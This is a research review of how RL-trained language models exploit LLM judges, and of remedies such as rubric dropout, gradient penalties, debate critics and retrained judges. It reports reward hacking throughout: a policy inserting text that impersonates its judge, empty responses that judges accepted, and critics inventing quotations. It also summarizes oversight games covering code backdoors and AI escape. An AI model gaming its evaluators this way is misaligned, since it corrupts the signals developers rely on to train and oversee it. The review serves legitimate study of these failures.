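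The improvement on medical questions is less certain. Almost every setting had only one training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria left out. Those two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 for the policy always graded on the full rubric. Differences of 1 to 3 points on these questions could be luck, and so could a drop of 0.5 points when about 60% of the criteria were missing.

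Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and leaving out whole groups. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points in six settings. The 2.8-point gain is on medical questions, where they ran each method twice and compared the later runs. In the earlier runs, leaving out groups scored 1.1 points lower than leaving out single criteria.

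When the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes over the training questions, the policy trained with half of each rubric stayed ahead, which makes it less likely that the method only postpones the decline. The method doesn't prevent the decline, however. On science questions, the score Claude gave still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak by step 600. A developer who could run occasional checks with Claude would have done better to stop near step 200, even with the full rubric.

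### Avoiding rewards that depend on small details

The usual way to prevent reward hacking is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that it had about the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't prevent the collapse in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Other remedies, such as debate, change how the judge reaches its verdict. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead change how the policy learns from the judge.

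They start from the idea that a judge's exploitable errors are often sharp peaks in the reward. If unusual formatting persuades a judge to give a wrong answer full marks, a small change to the response makes a large difference to its score. True quality usually changes more gradually. Ackermann and colleagues therefore steer the policy toward regions where small changes to its parameters make little difference to the reward:

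objective = average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly in that direction and computes the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to work out how to change the parameters so that the gradient shrinks. In one of the paper's setups, this raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, a negligible increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

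Their main test with a prompted judge used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so it measures accuracy and is weak evidence about open-ended writing. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that saw the correct answer along with the policy's solution. The researchers also trained policies with a program that checked the answers. If the program is treated as the stronger judge, their results show what share of the gain each method kept with the weaker judge.

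| Policy and method | Trained with the program | Trained with the judge | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, no penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 36% |
| 0.5B, KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 51% |
| 0.5B, gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 71% |
| 1.5B, no penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% | −101% |
| 1.5B, KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% | 52% |
| 1.5B, gradient penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% | 79% |

The untrained policies scored 3.0% and 37.5%. Without a penalty, the larger policy lost nearly all its accuracy, even though the judge was given the correct answer. With the gradient penalty, training with the same judge retained 79% of the gain. So the retained share depends on the training algorithm as well as the judges. The results for the smaller policy are averages of three runs, and the differences between methods are much larger than the variation between runs. Some of the gains probably come from learning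 the required answer format, which also earned reward.

The researchers then tried stronger judges with the smaller policy. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and the gradient penalty reached about the same accuracy as training with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes, so the time saved by using the smaller judge offset the time added by the penalty. Because only the smaller judge's run used the penalty, this result doesn't show that the smaller judge would retain all of the larger one's gain on its own.

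Ackermann and colleagues also tested the method on open-ended instructions, with reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the policies' responses with reference answers.

| Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

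The gradient penalty did best at every policy size, but it beat the KL penalty by less than 2 points for the two smaller policies. When the researchers repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with reward models of different accuracy, the advantage was clearest with the less accurate ones. But the same model supplied the preferences and judged the comparisons, as in Liu and colleagues' study, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its preferences. These runs also lasted at most 1,000 steps.

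In the mathematics runs, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge. A developer can measure the gradient without an evaluator, so a sharp rise could serve as an early warning. It would miss errors that don't form sharp peaks, such as a judge's steady preference for a certain style. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could push a policy toward such errors, although they didn't see this happen.

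## Whether the judge's own strength or its distance behind the policy matters

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two explanations for why a fixed judge fails as training goes on, the gap account and the judge account. On the gap account, the judge's reliability depends on its ability relative to the policy's. A fixed judge therefore gets worse as the policy overtakes it, and every better policy needs a better judge. On the judge account, the judge's own error rate determines how far any policy can exploit it. A judge that holds up today would then also hold up against stronger policies, and developers could test and improve it separately from the policy.

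Most of the experiments described so far can't separate the effect of the judge's own strength from the effect of its distance behind the policy. Replacing a judge with a smaller one while keeping the same policy raises the judge's error rate and also puts it further behind the policy. Kenton and colleagues also changed both when they deliberately weakened the judge in their mathematics runs and saw faster reward hacking.

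### The gap account at its best

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the gap account its most precise form. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get something past it. Each has an Elo rating for its role, and the overseer's chance of winning is:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

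The ratings in turn depend on general ability, which the researchers take from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. Below some minimum ability a model can't play the role at all, and above some maximum extra ability doesn't help. In between, the rating rises in a straight line:

rating = constant + slope × general ability

Both accounts are special cases of this model. If the overseer's slope equals the opponent's, only the difference between their abilities affects the result, as the gap account holds. If the opponent's slope is zero, only the overseer's ability affects the result, as the judge account holds.

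Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having many language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, villagers look for a hidden killer. In the debate game, a judge picks between two debaters. In the third game, the overseer looks for a backdoor in a program, and in the fourth, set in a simulated company, it tries to stop an AI from escaping. The last column gives the estimated success rate when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability, with the best number of intermediate overseers.

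| Game | Overseer's skill as ability rises | Opponent's skill as ability rises | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoors in code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Escape simulation | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The debate figure overstates how well the judge did, because a judge that guesses is right half the time. In debate and the escape simulation, the opponent's ability made little difference, which better fits the view that the judge's own strength matters. The backdoor game best fits the view that the gap between judge and policy matters, but stronger models won there mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones.

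These games also used prompted models, with no training. A policy in reinforcement learning gets thousands of attempts against the same judge, so it may find errors it could never have found by reasoning about the judge. Engels and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback as a setting still to be tested.

### Wang's crossed experiment

An experiment has to vary both the policy and the judge to separate the accounts. Wang did this in October 2026 with grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, so the results concern right and wrong answers, not open-ended writing. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems before reinforcement learning. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Wang trained twelve combinations of policy and judge with GRPO for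 150 to 250 steps, with two to four runs each.

The judge read the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and it had to say, without reasoning first, whether the final answer was correct. Its reward depended on how much more likely it was to answer "yes" than "no".

Before training, Wang measured a judge's strength by its AUC (area under the curve) on the policy's own answers. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

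To measure how far a policy exploits its judge, Wang first set a threshold for each combination so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The fooled fraction then tracks wrong answers:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) ÷ (1 − share accepted at the start)

With the smaller policy, for example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers at the start and about 86% late in training. The rate rose by about 60 percentage points out of a possible 73.5, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.8. A fraction of 1 would mean the judge accepted every wrong answer.

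The table shows the seven judges used to train the smaller policy. The fooled fraction is averaged over steps 101 to 150, and the last two columns are for held-out problems.

| Judge | AUC | Fooled fraction | Answers the judge accepts | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
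| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

Judges with a higher AUC were generally fooled less, and within each family the larger judge was fooled less than the smaller one. But size predicted this poorly across families, as the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85. AUC didn't fully predict it either, since the Qwen 3B and Llama 8B judges had almost the same AUC but ended at 0.82 and 0.67.

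The wrong answers that the judges accepted mostly came from ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. The strongest judge accepted one solution in which every step was correct until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

### How the two accounts fared

Wang defines the gap as the judge's lead over the policy before training:

lead = log(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

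Accuracy here means the share of problems the policy solves. If the gap account is right, judges with a larger lead should be fooled later and less often. Across the 12 combinations, the final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and only −0.30 with its lead (−0.80 to 0.34).

Wang had also picked two pairs of combinations before training any policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. In each pair, the combination with the larger lead had the weaker judge, so the accounts predict opposite results.

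| Policy and Qwen judge | Judge's lead | AUC | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 | Steps to 0.5 | Final fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1** | | | | | |
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
| **Pair 2** | | | | | |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | 22 | 37 | 0.65 |

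In both pairs, the judge with the larger lead over the policy was fooled sooner and more deeply, which contradicts the explanation based on the gap between judge and policy. The planned comparison used the time to 0.5, but that threshold is just above the level where the 7-billion-parameter judge usually settled. The time to 0.3 is more reliable and gives the same result.

Wang concludes that the data can't formally separate the two accounts. For a given policy, the lead is the AUC converted to another scale, minus a constant, so the two measures rank that policy's judges identically. Only the comparison between two policies can distinguish the accounts. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and even that interval is too narrow, because the 12 combinations share judges and policies.

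Four judges trained both policies, which allows a more direct comparison.

| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 0.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.677 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 0.697 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Every judge was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from the stronger policy. So the gap account is right that a judge's error rate depends partly on the policy it judges. But the stronger policy didn't end up fooling its judge more. The one apparent exception, with the 7-billion-parameter judge, disappears after correcting for answers that the automatic checker misread.

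Earlier evidence on policy size is mixed too. Wang notes that Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized about as much as their usual 1.2-billion-parameter one, though they said this contradicted some of their other results. Wang also cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. A comparison of two small policies can't rule out such a change in more capable ones.

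The gap account is mainly a claim about judges weaker than their policies, and Wang's experiment hardly tests that case. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy solved 61%, so the two were about equally able. The judge also came from a newer model family than the policy. It was fooled about as quickly as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and both ended close to the worst possible result, at 0.98 for the smaller judge and 0.97 for the larger.

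### No judge produced a clear gain

None of the 12 combinations raised average held-out accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point in training, and accuracy fell with most of the weaker judges. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly for 150 steps, the larger policy gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), but the smaller one's gain of 0.022 could have been due to chance. The larger policy could therefore learn more than it did from the judges, but for the smaller policy the training recipe may have been too short or too weak.

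The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much of a gain a weaker judge retains, because there was almost no gain. It measures how fast and how far judges fail. A policy might be slower to exploit a judge that gives it a real chance to improve, since real improvement would also earn reward.

Accuracy on the training samples would have greatly overstated the improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's randomly sampled answers were 23 percentage points more accurate after 50 steps. But when the policy always chose its most likely next token, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the apparent progress came from the policy giving its usual answer more consistently. This is a reason to distrust gains measured on training samples, but not a sign of reward hacking, since it also happened early in the runs with correct rewards.

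Wang used one task, one judging prompt, judges that didn't reason, and no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Judges that reason or follow a rubric might behave differently.

### Judges that age

Developers often keep a judge for longer than one training run, so a judge trained on solutions from one generation of models has to grade solutions from the next. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a judge's accuracy in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges with 8 and 24 billion parameters to pick the correct one of two solutions to an olympiad-style mathematics problem, both written by the same model. The older models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, solved 42% to 50%. A judge got credit only if it chose correctly with the solutions shown in both orders, so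 random guessing would score 25%.

On new problems, judges trained on the older models' solutions scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower when judging the newer models' solutions than when judging the older models' solutions. The drop occurred with all three base models and all three training methods. Judges with no special training also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer solutions, so part of the drop comes from the newer solutions being harder to judge.

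Retraining helped in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The average drop was 3.6 points, and the average benefit of training on newer solutions was 4.1 points. A 24-billion-parameter judge had the largest drop.

| Solutions used to train the judge | Score on older models' solutions | Score on newer models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Older models' | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| Newer models' | 68.5 | 71.1 |

After training on newer solutions, the same base model judged them about as well as it had judged the older ones, without having to be larger or more capable. For this judge, most of the problem was that the solutions were unfamiliar, which neither account describes well. A developer who saw only the first row might conclude that the policy had become too strong for the judge and pay for a larger one, when newer training data would have been enough.

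Continuing to train the old judge takes less compute but worked less well. Singh and colleagues recommend it as a balanced compromise, but in their raw scores on new problems and newer solutions, these judges gained 0 to 3.3 points, while judges trained from scratch on the newer solutions gained 4.3 to 7.0. The continued training was shorter, which may explain some of the difference.

A judge's score can drop more on new questions than on solutions from new models. The 24-billion-parameter judge trained on newer solutions scored 81.3 on fresh solutions to problems from its training set, but 71.1 on problems it had never seen. The drop with newer models also depends on the subject, and was only 0.1 to 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that relies more on knowledge.

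Singh and colleagues tested judges on fixed sets of solutions, without training a policy against them. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, so a judge could go out of date faster than these figures suggest.

### Predicting reward hacking before training

If the judge account were the whole story, a developer could predict reward hacking by testing the judge alone. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that this leaves out how often the policy triggers each flaw. Their measure, called exposure, takes both into account:

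exposure = responses per training step × how often the policy writes this kind of response × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts one kind of empty response 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and that the policy writes the first in 1% of its responses and the second in 4%. With 256 responses per step, the first receives about 2.3 undeserved rewards per step and the second about 6.1, so the policy should exploit the second flaw first, even though the judge rejects that kind of response more often.

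The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics with seven judges, each given the correct answer for comparison. They tracked 14 known kinds of response that contain no solution. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one of these kinds. The kind it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs. It was the kind the judge accepted most often in 6 of those runs and the kind the policy produced most often in 2.

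They also tested how well each measure separated exploited flaws from the rest, again using AUC.

| Measured before training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the flaw | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces it | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

A judge's ordinary accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting which judges were at risk of exploitation, because some of the more accurate judges were exploited more. Accuracy is also a single number per judge, so it can't be used to predict which flaw a policy will find.

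Before training in ten further runs, the researchers recorded which flaw they expected the policy to exploit first, and they were right in nine. Doubling exposure about halved the number of steps before exploitation began, so exposure also roughly predicted timing.

Reward hacking occurred only on problems that the policy usually failed. This is partly because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, but if it accepts five, each gets only +0.77. An undeserved reward therefore has much more influence on a hard problem. This complicates the view that the judge's distance behind the policy is what matters, because a stronger policy finds the same problems easier and may be less likely to exploit the judge on them, although the risk returns when developers move the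 policy on to harder problems.

The predictions worked under favourable conditions. The untrained policy wrote the 14 kinds of response so rarely (19 times in 174,760) that the researchers had to add examples to its fine-tuning data. These examples made up about a quarter of the data in the main runs. In control runs without them, the policy didn't exploit any of the 14 within 300 steps. Exposure also can't predict flaws missing from the list, and it predicts only the first flaw to be exploited. In several runs, another flaw that the judge accepted more often later took over.

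Wang used measurements made before training to predict how badly three new judges would be fooled. AUC ranked all three correctly, though a random ranking would do so one time in six. Its predictions of the final fooled fraction were off by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.19 for a more elaborate measure that had looked better on earlier judges.

### The experiment that would decide

A decisive test would use Wang's design with policies ranging from much weaker than the judge to much stronger. One could train Qwen policies with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, pairing each with judges of all three sizes. The two accounts predict different results for this test.

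| Comparison | Judge account | Gap account |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, stronger policy | Fooled equally | Fooled more |
| Stronger judge and stronger policy, same gap | Fooled less | Fooled equally |

One could also fit the formula from Engels and colleagues to the results. A slope near zero for the policy would support the account that the judge's own strength matters, while equal slopes for judge and policy would support the account that the gap between them matters. The policy's slope could well fall between zero and the judge's slope, which would partly support both accounts.

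All the policies in such an experiment should start with the same success rate on their training problems, because the results from Lyu and colleagues suggest that difficulty alone affects reward hacking. The researchers should first confirm that training with correct rewards clearly improves every policy, which Wang's recipe didn't do. They should test the judges with and without fresh training on each policy's responses, to separate lack of ability from lack of familiarity. They should also measure how well each judge solves the problems itself, which Wang did for only two of the eight judges.

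Wang's whole study took about 67 hours on a single A100 GPU or the equivalent. Larger models would cost far more per run, but a well-funded lab could afford to repeat the study with them. Repeating it on open-ended tasks would be harder, because those tasks have no answer key and people would have to grade the responses.

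## Training a policy when no stronger judge exists

Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of models to grade the next, in which case the policy will often become more capable than its judge during training. Researchers have tried four main approaches to this problem: giving the judge a critic's arguments, training a strong judge on a weak one's labels, retraining the judge as the policy improves, and transferring what a smaller model learned to a larger one.

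### A critic that argues against the policy

In debate training, a critic argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides. A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to check the one step the critic points to.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested training without a stronger judge on competition-style mathematics, so their results concern right and wrong answers, not open-ended writing. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

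The policy writes a solution, and the same model, prompted as a critic, critiques it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solution's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critique's reward is the rest, so six favourable votes give 0.75 to the solution and 0.25 to the critique. Training improves the model in both roles. After training, developers drop the critic role and use only the policy's first answer.

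| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

The performance gap recovered (PGR), with the judge-alone policy as the lower reference, is:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%

The policy's starting accuracy was a little below 66.7%, so the judge alone retained at least 56% of the gain from correct answers, and the judge with a critic retained at least 76%. If the starting accuracy were 65%, the shares would be 62% and 79%.

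Both differences are small, so the PGR is imprecise. Kenton and colleagues trained three policies with the judge alone, four with a critic and only one with correct answers. If the true peak of the policy trained with correct answers were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the PGR would be 66%. If the debate policies' true peak were 73.69%, the lower end of their interval, the PGR would be 23%.

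With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before. This stability matters more than the extra 2 points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

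Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained solutions on only half of each batch, so the policy had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses in a given number of steps. A judge-only run with the same settings would show how much this mattered.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a reply from the policy. Accuracy and the judge's reliability held up best with the reply and worst without a critic. With the reply, the policy trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the normal judge with a critic. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply gave no advantage.

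An extra round can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness, but the arguments were often poor. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and the policy replied with accusations in capital letters. Even with the normal judge, the critic learned to quibble over correct solutions despite instructions to confirm them, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution.

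The critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the policy's accuracy rose but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

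Another test shows that debate may be limited by the difficulty of convincing the judge. The researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for classifying them, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Some simpler changes failed. Having the judge choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking than having it score them one at a time. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak performance. Debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, so the critic apparently has to be trained along with the policy.

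### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic improves a weak judge's verdicts, but did not train a policy on them. A stronger model solved programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The judge read either the solver's defence of its answer alone or that defence along with a critic's arguments. The critic was the same model as the solver and could agree or disagree with the answer.

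The table gives the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, when the researchers added the critic. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking, based on a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Solver / judge | Task | Solved alone, solver / judge | Change with critic | Judge checked, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
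| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the last two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic didn't help. Every solver was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that alone wasn't enough. Where the critic did help, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that a critic can raise a judge roughly to its own level but no higher.

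The judge also has to check what the critic claims. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the work by Elasky and colleagues, describes a programming task to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The solver's program rejected only cases where s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested n = 3 and s = 3, an impossible case because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program. In a failed case from the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly objected that the program broke at n = 0, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that wasn't in the code.

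Where debate worked, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. In the earlier model of a noisy judge, this raises t − f by about 0.07 to 0.10, which would strengthen the training signal as long as the policy didn't learn to defeat the critic.

The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so these results can't show which matters more. The size of the benefit also depends on the judge's prompt. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

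Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the verdicts, which seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' weakened-judge runs, where a reply helped. One likely reason is that the critics in those runs had learned in training to bluff, which gave the policy more to correct. An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, but training models to argue for one side unopposed made no difference.

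*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that even a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns from debate. It also shows that an adversarial debate is sometimes not the best way to learn from a given judge.

### Building a stronger judge from weak labels

Developers can use a weak judge's labels to train a larger model to replace that judge. The larger model has probably learned a lot about quality during pretraining, so it may need the labels only to learn which qualities to score.

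Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels worked poorly for reward models when OpenAI first tried it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-4 recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks when it learned from a GPT-2-level model, but reward models recovered much less. The best remedy, first training the larger model further on unlabelled text, still left most of the gap. The paper also warns that such experiments may be too optimistic. Pretraining data contains many examples of human-level work but may contain few of work beyond that level. Future models will also have learned a lot about human mistakes, which could make it easier for them to copy their supervisors' errors.

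Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested how such a reward model performs on different data. They trained a small reward model on human or AI preferences and used it to label new pairs of responses. They then trained a larger model on those labels and had it choose the better response in other datasets on the same broad theme, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The table shows how often the Llama models chose correctly after training on the HelpSteer3 dataset.

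| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| 8B, the 1B model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 8B, the 1B model's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| 8B, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The larger model beat its supervisor on all three datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful it did little better than guessing. Even with the original labels it reached only 61% there, so the weak supervisor explains only part of the poor result.

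Le and colleagues separated the effect of weak labels from the effect of changing datasets across all their datasets and models. On unfamiliar datasets, the larger models trained on weak labels scored 6.37 points lower on average than models trained directly on those datasets' own labels. The change of dataset accounted for 5.22 of those points, which would have been lost even with the original labels, and the weak labels accounted for the other 1.15.

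Their method, anchoring, penalizes the larger model when its internal activity on a response moves far from that of a frozen copy. Anchoring cut the loss from weak labels to 0.23 points but couldn't remove the loss from changing datasets. The table above shows its most favorable results, because the researchers tuned the penalty's strength on HelpSteer3. When they trained Qwen models on the same dataset, the anchored 8B model scored lower on Anthropic Helpful than its 1.7B supervisor.

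In one setting, a method reached a PGR of 1,537%, but only because the model trained on the original labels beat the weak supervisor by less than 0.1 points.

The data a judge scores changes in a similar way during reinforcement learning, but Le and colleagues didn't train a policy. They had the reward models pick the best of four responses, and anchoring raised the success rate by 2.2 points on average. However, the RewardBench 2 results showed that a judge that selects well can still train a policy badly.

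### Retraining the judge alongside the policy

If a fixed judge falls behind the policy, developers can keep training the judge, and *EvoRS* (2026) argues that open-ended tasks require this. The difficulty is finding labels from another source, since training the judge on its own labels would reinforce its errors.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, get the labels from how the responses were produced. One copy of a model, the challenger, learns to write tasks on which the policy scores poorly, and the policy learns to answer them. The judge then learns from two kinds of pairs:

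- **Policy over challenger.** Both models answer the same task, and the method labels the policy's answer as better, because only the policy has trained to answer tasks.
- **Divided over direct.** The challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the policy answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The method labels this answer as better than the policy's direct one.

For a travel plan, for example, the policy might deal with transport, hotels, activities and restaurants separately.

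These labels are assumptions, so Chu and colleagues checked them by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses. In the first iteration, Opus agreed with 87.9% of the labels that favoured the policy over the challenger, but with only 21.1% of those that favoured divided answers. In later iterations, agreement fell to about 66% for the first kind as the tasks got harder, and rose to 70% to 80% for the second. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds, so by this measure only about 55% of its training labels were right in the first iteration.

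The main J-Zero experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base for ten iterations. The judges were ready-made reward models from the Skywork family. Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with two earlier methods that also let a model write its own tasks. R-Zero rewards answers that match the majority of the model's attempts, and G-Zero learns from the difference that hints make to the model's answers.

| Training | 11 tests with checkable answers | 3 open-ended tests |
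|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, fixed 8B judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, retrained 8B judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| J-Zero, fixed 3B judge | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero, retrained 3B judge | 52.6 | 22.3 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two iterations, while J-Zero with the retrained 8B judge was still improving after ten. With the 8B judge fixed, J-Zero's policy improved about as quickly for three iterations and then levelled off. If the retrained judge counts as the stronger one, training with the fixed judge retained 60% of the stronger judge's gain on open-ended tests and 82% on checkable ones.

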